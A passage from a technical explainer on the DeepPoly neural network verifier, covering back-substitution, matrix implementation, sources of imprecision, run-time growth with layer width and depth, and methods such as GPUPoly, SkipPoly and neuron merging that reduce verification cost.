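DeepPoly therefore adds one more affine neuron, x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂, and back-substitutes from there. The first substitution gives

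x₁₃ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1,

and x₁₀ is gone. After that x₉ becomes x₇, and x₇ becomes x₅ + x₆. The lower bound is then 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The upper bound is

x₅ + x₆ + 1 ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 3 = x₁ + 3 ≤ 4.

The margin lies in [1, 4], so x₁₁ is the larger output for every input in the region and the network is robust there. The margin's true range is [1, 3].

Subtracting first gives a tighter bound. Suppose we had instead traced x₁₁ and x₁₂ back to the inputs separately, then subtracted the resulting expressions. The last row of the table gives x₁₁ ≥ 1 and x₁₂ ≤ 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.5, so the difference is at least −0.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this is −1, no better than subtracting the ranges. The two copies of x₁₀ can't cancel because back-substitution has already replaced them with different linear expressions.

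This network is fairly easy to verify. Once the margin is written as x₉ + 1, the proof needs only the fact that a ReLU output is never negative, so plain intervals would be enough from there. The deeper substitutions tighten the upper bound. For example, the bound of 4 would prove that the margin stays below 4.5, but plain intervals would not, because they allow x₉ = 4 and therefore a margin of 5.

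For a classifier with r labels, DeepPoly adds r − 1 such neurons, one for each wrong label, and each neuron needs a positive lower bound.

### Whole layers as matrix products

Handling one neuron and one coefficient at a time would be very slow, so a program can put the expressions for all the neurons of a layer into one matrix A. It has a row for each neuron whose bound we want and a column for each neuron that the expressions currently refer to. A starts as the layer's weight matrix. Going back through a ReLU layer multiplies each entry by the slope of a line and adds to the expressions' constants. Going back through an affine layer with weights W and constants b replaces A by AW and adds Ab to the expressions' constants.

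The starting matrix for the upper bounds of x₇ and x₈ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both entries in the first row are positive, so they are multiplied by the upper slope 0.5, and the row becomes (0.5, 0.5) with constant 2. In the second row, the entry −1 is multiplied by the slope of x₆'s lower line, which is 0, so the row becomes (0.5, 0) with constant 1. Multiplying by the first layer's weights, whose rows are also (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). These are the expressions x₁ + 2 and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 from above.

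Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, write the lower bound on a single output of a network with L weight matrices as one long product:

W⁽ᴸ⁾ D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾ x + constant.

Each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes for one ReLU layer. The diagonal entry is 0 or 1 for a stable neuron, and the slope of the lower or upper line for an unstable neuron. For a margin, W⁽ᴸ⁾ is the row of last-layer weights for the correct class minus the row for the other class, so the final check uses the same procedure.

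The product has to be computed from left to right because the matrices D are not known in advance. Each entry depends on the sign of the coefficient accumulated from the output side, so the program has to check the signs after every affine layer. The signs can also differ between neurons. In the example, x₇ needs the slopes 0.5 and 0.5 for its upper bound and x₈ needs 0.5 and 0, so the two rows can't share a single D. They could if every unstable neuron had lower and upper lines with the same slope. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) makes that choice, so its backward pass is linear. DeepPoly gives up this linearity so that it can use a lower line that suits the interval better.

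It is easy to make mistakes when translating the one-neuron rule into matrix code. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, point out that multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n table can mean matching the list with the rows or with the columns. Standard libraries apply a default without an error message, and the wrong choice can give unsound bounds. Their compiler, Neuton, automatically generates the matrix operations from a description of DeepPoly for a single neuron, which is about 20 lines long. They proved that this translation preserves the description's meaning.

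### How this differs from backpropagation

Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also goes backwards through the network and multiplies by the same weight matrices. Wong and Kolter describe the computation that bounds one output as a pass through a network "almost identical to the backpropagation network".

Backpropagation and back-substitution treat ReLUs differently. Backpropagation works at one input, where each ReLU is either on or off, and multiplies by 1 or 0. Back-substitution uses linear bounds that hold over the whole region. For example, near the input (0.5, 0), x₃ and x₄ are both positive, so x₇ = 2x₁ and its derivative with respect to x₁ is 2. Over the full square of inputs, DeepPoly's upper bound for x₇ is x₁ + 2, which has slope 1 and a constant term that backpropagation does not need. If every ReLU is stable on the region, the network is a single affine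 function there, and back-substitution's coefficients are exactly the gradient.

The number of starting points matters much more in practice. Training needs the gradient of one number, the loss, so backpropagation starts once, at the end of the network. A single backward pass would also be enough for a margin if all the ReLU lines were already available. But the lines in each hidden layer after the first depend on concrete bounds that require back-substitution through all the earlier layers. As Müller and colleagues emphasise, DeepPoly has to start from every layer, and the intermediate layers usually contain far more neurons than the last one. In the MNIST network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons each, DeepPoly has to compute 6,000 concrete bounds before the nine margins.

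The algorithm therefore consists of two nested loops. The outer loop goes forward through the layers, and for each layer the inner loop goes back to the input. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) spells out both loops for a verifier applied to neural decoders for wireless image transmission. That verifier also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient descent over several rounds. DeepPoly is the special case that fixes the slopes by a rule and goes through the layers once.

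### Keeping the best of several bounds

Each expression produced during back-substitution is a valid bound, so a program can turn it into a number at any step by inserting the concrete bounds of the neurons it contains. Müller and colleagues describe a version that does this at each layer and keeps the tightest result. For the upper bound of x₇, the candidates are 4 from x₅ + x₆, 4 from 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2, and 3 from x₁ + 2.

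With the rules as Singh and colleagues define them, the last candidate is always at least as tight as the earlier ones. It is the exact extreme value over S, and S lies inside the box of concrete bounds, so inserting those bounds earlier can't give a tighter result. The earlier candidates help when an implementation stores concrete bounds that are tighter than S implies. The most obvious example is a stored lower bound of 0 for a ReLU output whose symbolic lower bound is x.

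Let x lie in [−1, 3] and y = ReLU(x), for which DeepPoly chooses the lower line y ≥ x. Suppose the next neuron is z = y + 0.5. Substituting back to x gives z ≥ x + 0.5 ≥ −0.5, so a ReLU applied to z looks unstable. Stopping at y and using y ≥ 0 gives z ≥ 0.5, which is the true minimum, so the ReLU is stable. Keeping the better of the two bounds avoids an unnecessary relaxation. These intermediate bounds also let a program stop substituting once further steps can't help, which reduces computation.

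### Where precision is lost and how the loss grows

DeepPoly loses precision on a ReLU network only at unstable neurons, so its margins are exact on any region where every neuron is stable, however deep the network is.

The error in the upper bound on x₇ comes from two of the example's three unstable neurons, x₅ and x₆. The bound x₁ + 2 reaches 3 at x₁ = 1. If x₂ = 0, then x₃ and x₄ are both 1, so both ReLUs output 1, but the upper line allows 1.5 for each. If x₂ = 1, the line is exact for x₅ and too high by 1 for x₆. The total error is 1 in both cases. It passes unchanged through the stable x₉ and explains the full difference between the computed maximum margin of 4 and the true maximum of 3.

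Part of the loss arises because DeepPoly chooses each neuron's bound by the sign of its coefficient alone, and keeps only one lower line to use when that sign is positive. Salman and colleagues call such methods greedy because they take the worst case for each neuron without considering the others. A linear program that keeps both lower lines can give a tighter bound. For 2y − x in the earlier example, DeepPoly's bound is −1, while the linear program finds the true minimum of 0, as back-substitution did with the lower slope ½. Xu and colleagues note that, more generally, back-substitution with the best lower slopes can match the linear program if both start from the same concrete bounds for the hidden neurons. The upper line's error remains even then, because the linear program uses the same upper line.

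An error in one layer can also cause new errors in the next. Suppose the second hidden layer computes x₅ + x₆ − 2.5 in place of x₇. The true range is [−2.5, −0.5], so the ReLU after it always outputs 0. DeepPoly's upper bound is still too high by 1, which gives [−2.5, 0.5]. DeepPoly therefore treats the neuron as unstable and relaxes the ReLU with an upper line that reaches 0.5, although the real output is always 0. This relaxation adds its own error to the layers that follow.

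Wider intervals also loosen the relaxation of neurons that really are unstable. At x = 0, the gap between the upper line and ReLU is −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1] and 1 for [−2, 2]. The larger gap then widens the intervals in the next layer. Salman and colleagues list this recursion among the sources of looseness and expect it to be a particular problem for very deep and recurrent networks.

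The maximum depth DeepPoly can handle depends heavily on the network. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, puts the limit at about ten layers, beyond which the amplified errors prevent methods like DeepPoly from certifying any nontrivial robustness. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Müller and colleagues obtained proofs with DeepPoly's relaxation for a network with 34 layers and almost a million neurons. However, they had trained it with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks of that depth.

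## Why run time rises with layer width

On a fully connected network with wide layers, DeepPoly's run time grows roughly with the cube of the width N. Running the network on one image takes time proportional to N². The extra factor of N arises because DeepPoly does a separate back-substitution for every hidden neuron, and each takes about as much work as running the part of the network that leads up to that neuron.

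### From one neuron to the whole network

The expression for a neuron in the middle of the network starts with N coefficients, one for each neuron in the previous layer. Going back through the ReLUs only rescales these coefficients and adds constants, which takes about N multiplications. Going back through an affine layer takes N² multiplications, because DeepPoly replaces each of the N neurons in the expression with a weighted sum of N earlier neurons. It then adds up the terms that belong to the same earlier neuron. DeepPoly goes back through at most L layers, so one neuron takes O(N²·L) operations, where O(·) describes how the cost grows, ignoring constant factors.

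Bounding all N neurons in a layer takes O(N³·L) time. The coefficients of their N expressions form an N × N matrix, and back-substitution multiplies it by another N × N matrix for each affine layer it passes through. Each of these products takes N³ multiplications with the ordinary method. DeepPoly repeats this procedure for each of the L hidden layers, so the total time is O(N³·L²).

In the 2019 paper, Singh and colleagues give a cost of O(n²·L) for computing the concrete bounds of a single neuron, where n is the size of the largest layer and L is the number of layers. Müller and colleagues give a cost for the whole network that is cubic in the width and quadratic in the number of layers. The two figures are consistent, because multiplying the first by the number of hidden neurons, which is at most n·L, gives the second.

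Two other papers give the same growth rate. *Certified but Private* (2026) derives it for CROWN, a closely related verifier with the same two nested loops over the layers. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the cost as the number of neurons times the number of non-zero weights. A fully connected network has about L·N neurons and L·N² weights, so the product is again N³·L². The neurons-times-weights formula also applies to convolutional layers, where most weights are zero.

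### Why DeepPoly starts again at every layer

By the time DeepPoly reaches a layer, it has traced every neuron in the previous layer back to the inputs, but it discards the resulting expressions. If a verifier kept them, each neuron would have a lower and an upper expression over the d inputs. To bound a new neuron, the verifier would combine N stored expressions with d coefficients each, which takes N·d multiplications. The whole network would take about N²·d·L multiplications, so for a fixed input size, run time would grow with the square of the width instead of the cube.

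The bounds would be looser, though. In the twelve-variable network from the previous section, x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1. The stored upper expressions are x₁ + 2 for x₉ and 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.5 for x₁₀. Adding them up gives

x₁₁ ≤ 1.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 4.5 ≤ 6,

while back-substitution from x₁₁ itself gives 5.5. The difference arises because the two coefficients of x₆ can combine only if the substitution starts from x₁₁. So the cubic cost pays for the cancellation that makes DeepPoly more precise than simpler methods.

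DeepPoly can compute the bounds of all neurons in a layer in parallel, because each neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers. With enough processors, this shortens the run time considerably, but the number of operations stays the same, and DeepPoly still has to process the layers in order.

### Compared with running the network once

Running a network on one input takes one multiplication per weight. For a network with 784 input pixels, six hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs, that is 392,000 + 5 × 250,000 + 5,000, or about 1.65 million multiplications. A single back-substitution from a neuron in the sixth hidden layer takes about 1.4 million. DeepPoly does two back-substitutions, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, for each of the 2,500 neurons in the second to sixth hidden layers, or 5,000 in total.

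Memory use also grows, but only with the square of the width. Running the network requires storing the weights and the current layer's N values, and DeepPoly also has to store the N × N coefficient matrix. For N = 500, the matrix has 250,000 coefficients, which take 2 MB at eight bytes each, and it grows to 392,000 coefficients once the expressions are written in terms of the 784 input pixels. For N = 10,000, it has 100 million coefficients, which take 800 MB. A verifier that computes lower and upper bounds together needs two such matrices, and storing each coefficient as an interval to allow for rounding errors doubles the memory again. Depth affects memory less because the program can overwrite the matrix at each step.

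Convolutional networks run into this limit sooner because their layers contain so many neurons. ConvBig, an MNIST network that several papers use as a benchmark, has 25,088 neurons in its first hidden layer and 12,544 in its third. Tracing the whole third layer back to the first with a full matrix would require about 315 million coefficients, or 2.5 GB, for one bound per neuron. Müller and colleagues report that implementations based on standard matrix multiplication run out of memory on their 16 GB GPU for networks of about 170,000 neurons.

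A program can avoid this by processing a few rows at a time, since each row belongs to a different neuron and doesn't depend on the others. Müller and colleagues do this when a matrix does not fit into GPU memory. It reduces the memory needed at any moment, but not the number of multiplications.

### Counting the multiplications

The formula O(N³·L²) describes how run time grows when N is very large. It is less useful for the networks people usually verify, because it treats the input as another layer of width N. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so in a network with 100 neurons per layer, the input is by far the widest layer. The matrix sizes give a better estimate.

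Consider one bound per neuron in a network with L hidden layers of width N. The first hidden layer needs no matrix multiplication because its neurons are already expressions over the pixels. For hidden layer k, the coefficient matrix has to go back through layers k − 1 to 2, each of which takes N³ multiplications, and finally through the first layer, which takes N²·d. That makes (k − 2)N³ + N²d. Adding this up for k = 2 to L gives

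N³(L − 1)(L − 2)/2 + (L − 1)N²d.

Computing both bounds doubles the figure. The ReLU steps and the nine final margins add little. For L = 6 and d = 784, the formula becomes 10N³ + 3,920N²:

| Width N | 10N³ (millions) | 3,920N² (millions) | Total (millions) | Factor if N doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 39 | 49 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 80 | 157 | 237 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 1,250 | 980 | 2,230 | 6.2 |
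| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,920 | 13,920 | 6.9 |
| 2,000 | 80,000 | 15,680 | 95,680 | 7.3 |

Doubling the width would multiply the work by 4 if growth were quadratic and by 8 if it were cubic. At a width of 100, the last step to the pixels accounts for four fifths of the work, so growth is close to quadratic. The quadratic and cubic terms are equal at a width of N = 2d/(L − 2), which is 392 for this network. Growth comes close to cubic only at widths well above that. With colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 inputs, the two terms would be equal at N = 1,536.

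As N grows, verifying a network also takes more computation relative to running it. At a width of 100, computing one bound per neuron takes about 380 times as many multiplications as running the network once. The ratio rises to about 1,350 at a width of 500 and about 2,400 at 1,000.

This count assumes that every coefficient is non-zero and that the program back-substitutes every neuron to the pixels. A good implementation can skip part of the work, so the count is more useful for estimating how run time grows than how many seconds a run takes.

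### Measured run times

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues timed DeepPoly on four fully connected MNIST networks that differ in width and depth. They wrote their own version in C++, which handles one neuron at a time, and ran it on a 2.3 GHz Xeon processor. The times are averages per image:

| Network | Hidden layers at full width | ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 5 | 0.026 | 0.7 s |
| 6×200 | 5 | 0.015 | 2.4 s |
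| 9×100 | 8 | 0.026 | 1.4 s |
| 9×200 | 8 | 0.015 | 5.6 s |

The names are slightly misleading. The 6×100 network has five layers of 100 neurons followed by a layer of ten, for a total of 510. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the same total, and 1,610 for 9×200. Other papers use the notation differently. The 6×500 network that Müller and colleagues tested has six full hidden layers plus the outputs.

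With the correct numbers of layers, we can compare these times with the operation count:

| Change | Factor by the count | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|
| 6×100 to 6×200 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 9×100 to 9×200 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 6×100 to 9×100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6×200 to 9×200 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The count works well for depth but overestimates the effect of width. Rounding explains a little of this, since 0.7 s could be anything from 0.65 to 0.75 s, but the first factor would still be at most 3.8. The more likely reason is that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used a smaller ε for the wider networks. A smaller region gives narrower intervals, so more neurons are stable. Their program first checks for stability with plain interval arithmetic and uses back-substitution only if that check fails, so it skips back-substitution for more neurons on the wider networks. The deeper networks had the same ε as the shallower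 ones of equal width, which may be why the count matches the depth factors so well. If the smaller ε is the reason, the measured factors of 3.4 and 4.0 understate what doubling the width would do at a fixed ε.

The same problem affects the comparison of three related verifiers in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022), which used 6×100 and 6×200 networks, again with ε = 0.026 and 0.015. The time for α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lower lines, rose from 38 to 93 seconds (a factor of 2.4). PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together, went from 123 to 222 seconds (1.8), and DeepMIP, which uses an optimisation solver to reduce the errors of back-substitution, went from 302 to 801 seconds (2.7). All three do a lot of work besides plain back-substitution, so I would not infer much about DeepPoly from these times, except that wider layers slow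 down related verifiers too.

### What happens when the layers become narrower

A more direct test is to remove neurons from one network and see how much faster DeepPoly becomes. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) did this by merging neurons that behave alike.

The method runs a set of images through the network and records each neuron's output on every image. K-means clustering then groups neurons in the same layer whose outputs are close together across the images. In each group, the method keeps the neuron closest to the centre and deletes the rest. The remaining neuron keeps its incoming weights, and each of its outgoing weights becomes the sum of the corresponding outgoing weights across the group.

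This changes little. For example, if a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(w₇z₃ + w₈z₄ + w₉z₅), and z₄ and z₅ are almost equal on all the images, then deleting z₅ and giving z₄ the weight w₈ + w₉ leaves the result almost the same. The method uses binary search to set the number of groups for each layer, starting with the first hidden layer, and checks that the network's accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.

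Wide networks turned out to have more neurons to spare. With six hidden layers and an allowed loss of one percentage point of accuracy, Ashok and colleagues could remove the following shares:

| Original width | Neurons removed | Average width left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 87 |
| 200 | 30.2% | 140 |
| 300 | 39.9% | 180 |
| 1,000 | 61.7% | 383 |

Adding layers had no such effect. For networks of width 100 with three to six hidden layers, the share stayed between 13% and 21%. Most of the spare neurons were in the later layers. When Ashok and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall to about 95%, they could shrink the last three hidden layers to around 30 neurons each, whether the layers had started with 50 or 500.

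DeepPoly hit the one-hour time limit on the network with six layers of 1,000 neurons, but finished in less than 21 minutes on the merged version. Merging therefore made verification at least about three times faster, though the exact speedup is unknown because the first run never finished. If the remaining neurons were spread evenly over the layers, the operation count would fall by a factor of about 12.

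This result is about the smaller network. It is useful if one is willing to deploy that network in place of the original, but it does not prove anything about the original. Ashok and colleagues therefore also tried to transfer the proofs. They used a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons and 200 images. DeepPoly verified 197 of the images on the original network in 48 minutes. The table shows what happened after they removed neurons from four of the layers:

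| Neurons removed per layer | Share of network | Proofs transferred | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 min |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 min |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

Removing 14.7% of the neurons cut the run time by 25%. Clustering took 13 seconds and transferring the proofs took five, so DeepPoly itself took almost all of the 36 minutes. The operation count also falls by 25%, from 623 million to 469 million multiplications, if we adapt the formula to layers of unequal width. For the last row, the count falls by 33% and the time by 29%. This is a cleaner test of width than comparing 6×100 with 6×200, because the smaller networks come from the same original and are verified on the same images.

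However, the transfer soon fails. In the last row, DeepPoly still verified 196 images on the merged network, but none of those proofs carried over. To transfer a proof, the method must widen the bounds at each layer by the distance between the deleted neurons and the one that replaced them, and these additions grow toward the output. Ashok and colleagues give a small example in which the merged network's correct output is at least 5 and the other output is at most 4. If the distance is δ, the widened bounds are 5 − 2δ and 4 + δ, so the proof carries over only if δ is below 1/3.

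The argument for transferring proofs also seems to have a gap. The method measures the distance between neurons on a finite set of images, but the proof depends on this distance also limiting how far apart their bounds can be over the whole L∞ ball. Two neurons with the same values on every sampled image could still differ more elsewhere in the ball. Without an additional argument, the 195 transferred results don't have the same guarantee as DeepPoly proofs on the original network. This doesn't affect the timing results.

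This network could have lost about 40% of its neurons and stayed accurate enough, but the proofs stopped carrying over before half that many had been removed. Merging neurons confirms that narrower layers are faster to verify, but it only modestly reduces the time needed to verify a network that one isn't willing to change.

### Input size, sparse layers and stable neurons

Run time also rises with the number of inputs, because the term (L − 1)N²d in the operation count is proportional to that number. Singh and colleagues found DeepPoly slower on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, than on MNIST with networks of the same size, and attributed the difference to the larger number of pixels. For the original processor-based version of DeepPoly on networks with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, Müller and colleagues report a median of 8.3 seconds per image on MNIST and 15 seconds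 on CIFAR10, a factor of 1.8. The factor calculated from the operation count is 2.3, but the two tests used different values of ε, so we shouldn't expect exact agreement.

Convolutional layers take much less work than fully connected layers with the same number of neurons. In ConvBig, a neuron in the second hidden layer takes input from a patch of 4 × 4 positions in 32 channels, which is 512 of the previous layer's 25,088 neurons, or about 2%. The other weights are zero, so an implementation that skips them avoids most of the multiplications. The advantage shrinks as back-substitution reaches earlier layers, because each layer enlarges the patch. A neuron in the fourth hidden layer depends on up to 14 × 14 of the 28 × 28 positions in the first, which is a quarter of that layer.

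Müller and colleagues measured a median of 12 seconds for ConvBig with the processor-based version. ConvBig has about 48,000 neurons, 16 times as many as the fully connected network that took 8.3 seconds. ConvSuper, with 88,000 neurons, took 271 seconds. Training as well as size probably contributes to the large difference between the two convolutional networks, since only ConvBig was trained with DiffAI.

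DiffAI helps because it leaves fewer unstable neurons, and stable neurons take less work. If a faster method such as interval arithmetic has already shown that a neuron is stable, the verifier can skip its back-substitution, which removes a row from the coefficient matrix. If a neuron always outputs 0, its coefficient disappears from every later expression that passes through it, which removes a column. An unstable neuron can also drop out of an expression, but only when its lower line is 0 and the coefficient's sign means DeepPoly substitutes the lower line.

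Run time can rise even when a network's width and number of weights stay the same. On ConvBig, Singh and colleagues measured an average of 50 seconds for ε = 0.1, 61 seconds for 0.2 and 88 seconds for 0.3. The additional time presumably comes from neurons that became unstable as the input region grew with ε. On a smaller convolutional network, DeepPoly was up to twice as fast after DiffAI training as after the other kinds of training they tried.

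Differences in run time can be very large when an implementation skips stable neurons. Müller and colleagues used such an implementation on a GPU to test two versions of an 18-layer network with 558,000 neurons. The version trained with DiffAI took a median of 17 milliseconds per image. The other, trained against attacks but not for verification, took 397 seconds, although its ε was only about a sixteenth as large. Comparing run times across widths therefore means little unless the networks were trained the same way and the regions are the same size.

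Run time also depends on how far back the substitution goes. Singh, Sarita and colleagues, who built the Neuton compiler, limited the number of substitution steps on 32 networks. On some, stopping early made DeepPoly up to 139 times faster without losing precision, while others needed the full depth. They could not predict from the type of training which networks would need it.

### Does width also make the bounds looser?

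In the worst case, the error in DeepPoly's upper bound on a ReLU grows with the number of inputs to the neuron. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and n is even. The sum ranges from −n to n, so the line DeepPoly uses as the upper bound is half the sum plus n/2. If half of the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, the sum is 0 and the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper bound is n/2. The error is therefore 1 with two inputs and 50 with 100 inputs.

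Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove more generally that the error of the usual upper line can grow in proportion to the number of inputs to the neuron, even compared with the tightest convex enclosure that accounts for all of them. But these cases are specially constructed. If each weight in the example were 1/n instead of 1, the error would be ½ for any width. Weights in trained networks usually get smaller as layers get wider, so the real effect should be weaker than the worst case, and it depends on training.

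The experiments show no clear trend between layer width and the share of images verified. On CIFAR10 with ε = 0.001, Singh and colleagues verified 65% of the images for a network with 610 hidden neurons in six layers, 53% for one with 1,810 in nine layers, and 84% for one with 7,178 in seven layers. The last network has by far the widest layers and the best result. On MNIST with ε = 0.01, they verified 79% for 4,106 neurons in four layers and 69% for 1,810 in nine. Width did not prevent DeepPoly from proving robustness here. However, the networks also differ in depth, and a high share may only mean that the network itself is more robust, so we can't judge from these results how tight the bounds are.

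Separating the two would require training networks of several widths in the same way and comparing DeepPoly's bounds with the true ranges at the same ε. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues came closest, with 16 randomly initialised networks for each of the widths 100 and 200 and several values of ε, but they compared how many images different verifiers could verify, not the error in the bounds. If wider layers do loosen the bounds, run time would also rise, because looser bounds leave more neurons unstable and the verifier can skip less work.

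## Ways to reduce the cost

A verifier can run faster by doing less work, but this may loosen the bounds, in which case it proves fewer images robust. It can also do the same work more efficiently, which leaves the bounds unchanged apart from small rounding differences.

### Back-substituting fewer neurons or fewer layers

The 2019 paper on DeepPoly already described two ways to reduce computation in exchange for less precise bounds. A verifier can back-substitute only some of the neurons and use interval arithmetic for the rest. It can also stop back-substitution before reaching the inputs and insert the concrete bounds of the neurons in the layer where it stops. Both options are sound because every expression that arises during back-substitution is a valid bound.

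How much precision matters depends on which bounds the proof uses. In the twelve-variable network, stopping back-substitution immediately would leave the upper bound of x₇ at 4 instead of 3, but the robustness proof doesn't use this bound. If x₇ were x₅ + x₆ − 2.5 instead, stopping immediately would raise its upper bound from 0.5 to 1.5. The largest gap between the upper line and ReLU would then more than double, from 0.42 to 0.94, and the larger error would carry into all later layers.

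Leaving out neurons saves work roughly in proportion to the number left out. Stopping back-substitution early helps most in deep networks. In a network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 500 neurons each, full back-substitution takes about 2,230 million multiplications to compute one bound per neuron. Limiting back-substitution to two affine layers reduces this to about 1,270 million, and limiting it to one reduces it to about 700 million.

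At the extreme, a verifier can use intervals for all the hidden neurons and back-substitute only the outputs, as CROWN-IBP does. Less extreme methods use different techniques for different layers. Singh, Sarita and colleagues, who built the Neuton compiler, tested one called ZID, which uses zonotopes for the first layers, intervals for the middle ones and DeepPoly for the last. ZID was faster than DeepPoly on all 32 of their networks. Its average precision was 51%, compared with 23% for intervals and 74% for DeepPoly.

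### Skipping neurons that are already stable

DeepPoly can skip back-substitution for neurons already known to be stable without losing precision, because the ReLU rule is exact for them and tighter concrete bounds would not change it. Müller and colleagues built this shortcut into GPUPoly, their version of DeepPoly for graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of simple calculations at once.

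GPUPoly first runs a quick interval pass through the whole network to get rough bounds for every neuron. At each ReLU layer, it copies the rows of the undecided neurons, whose inputs could be positive or negative, into a smaller matrix and back-substitutes only those. During back-substitution, it regularly computes numeric bounds from the expressions and drops the rows of neurons that are no longer undecided. It then repeats the interval pass for the later layers, where the tighter bounds may leave fewer neurons undecided.

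In the twelve-variable network, the intervals for x₇ and x₈ are [0, 4] and [−2, 2]. The first interval shows that x₇ is stable, so GPUPoly would back-substitute only x₈. The upper bound of x₇ would stay at 4, whereas the original method would lower it to 3. The looser bound doesn't affect later bounds, because x₉ = x₇ in both cases and back-substitution of any later expression containing x₉ continues to the inputs.

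The argument relies on ReLU having stable cases. DeepPoly's lines for sigmoid and tanh always depend on the exact ends of the interval, so a verifier could not skip those neurons in the same way.

Removing rows is slightly awkward on a GPU because thousands of threads work at the same time and each needs the new position of its row. GPUPoly marks each row 1 if it stays and 0 if it goes. A kept row's new position is the number of 1s before it, so with the marks 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the three remaining rows move to positions 0, 1 and 2. The checks for stable neurons take very little time compared with back-substitution, so even when no neuron is stable, GPUPoly is about as fast as it would be without them.

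### How far back is worth going

In Neuton, changing the maximum number of back-substitution steps takes a one-line edit to the description of DeepPoly. For the depth study in the previous section, Singh, Sarita and colleagues could therefore try every depth from zero to the whole network.

Run time rose with the depth of back-substitution, but the effect on precision depended on how the network was trained. On networks with standard training, further steps generally kept improving precision. On networks trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, precision improved over the first few steps and then levelled off. Singh, Sarita and colleagues saw this pattern in both fully connected and convolutional networks. Stopping early can therefore save a lot of time on some networks, because the later steps add little precision.

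Since these are only tendencies, one could start with a small depth and increase it if the proof fails. This would waste some work on images that need the full depth or that DeepPoly can't verify at any depth.

SkipPoly, another variant of DeepPoly, takes fewer but larger steps by writing its bounds in terms of neurons two layers back instead of one. For example, DeepPoly's bound x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1 can become x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₅ − 0.5x₆ + 1, because x₈ = x₅ − x₆. This loses no precision here, because going back through a ReLU only rescales each coefficient, so no terms could have cancelled at the skipped layer. SkipPoly matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on 16.

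Taking fewer steps does not necessarily reduce the arithmetic. When DeepPoly goes back through an affine layer, it multiplies positive and negative coefficients by the same weights, so one matrix product is enough. SkipPoly's bounds already include the ReLU lines, which differ between lower and upper bounds, so it seems to need one product for the positive coefficients and another for the negative ones.

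Later measurements fit this explanation. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) timed both methods on an MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons. In Neuton, SkipPoly took 6.4 ms per image and DeepPoly took 9.5 ms. In their own system, Scepter, which has much less overhead per step, SkipPoly took 1.22 ms and DeepPoly took 0.66 ms. SkipPoly was probably faster in Neuton because it incurred the overhead less often.

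A third variant, ReuseCert, reuses expressions from earlier back-substitutions at later layers. DeepPoly discards these expressions because starting afresh lets more terms cancel. ReuseCert was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but losing those cancellations reduced its average precision to 53%, compared with DeepPoly's 74%.

### Following the patches in convolutional networks

In convolutional layers, a verifier can save work without affecting the bounds by leaving out the zero coefficients outside each neuron's patch. Müller and colleagues call the neurons that can appear in the expression after m steps the m-th dependence set. If Wₘ is the width of the patch, then

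W₀ = 1 and Wₘ₊₁ = (Wₘ − 1)·s + f,

where f is the width of the filter in the layer being substituted and s is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves between neighbouring outputs. The formula is easy to check. The first neuron in a row of Wₘ neurons needs f positions in the layer before, and each further neuron shifts the filter by s.

For example, suppose a neuron applies a 3 × 3 filter to the previous layer, which itself uses 2 × 2 filters. Both strides are 1 and every layer has two channels. The patch widths are then W₁ = 3 and W₂ = (3 − 1)·1 + 2 = 4. If the previous layer is 5 × 5 and the one before it is 6 × 6, the expression has 3·3·2 = 18 coefficients instead of 50 after the first step, and 4·4·2 = 32 instead of 72 after the second.

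Larger strides make the patches grow faster. In ConvBig, the MNIST network from the previous section, tracing a neuron in the fourth layer back through filters of width 4, 3 and 4 with strides 2, 1 and 2 gives patches of width 4, 6 and 14.

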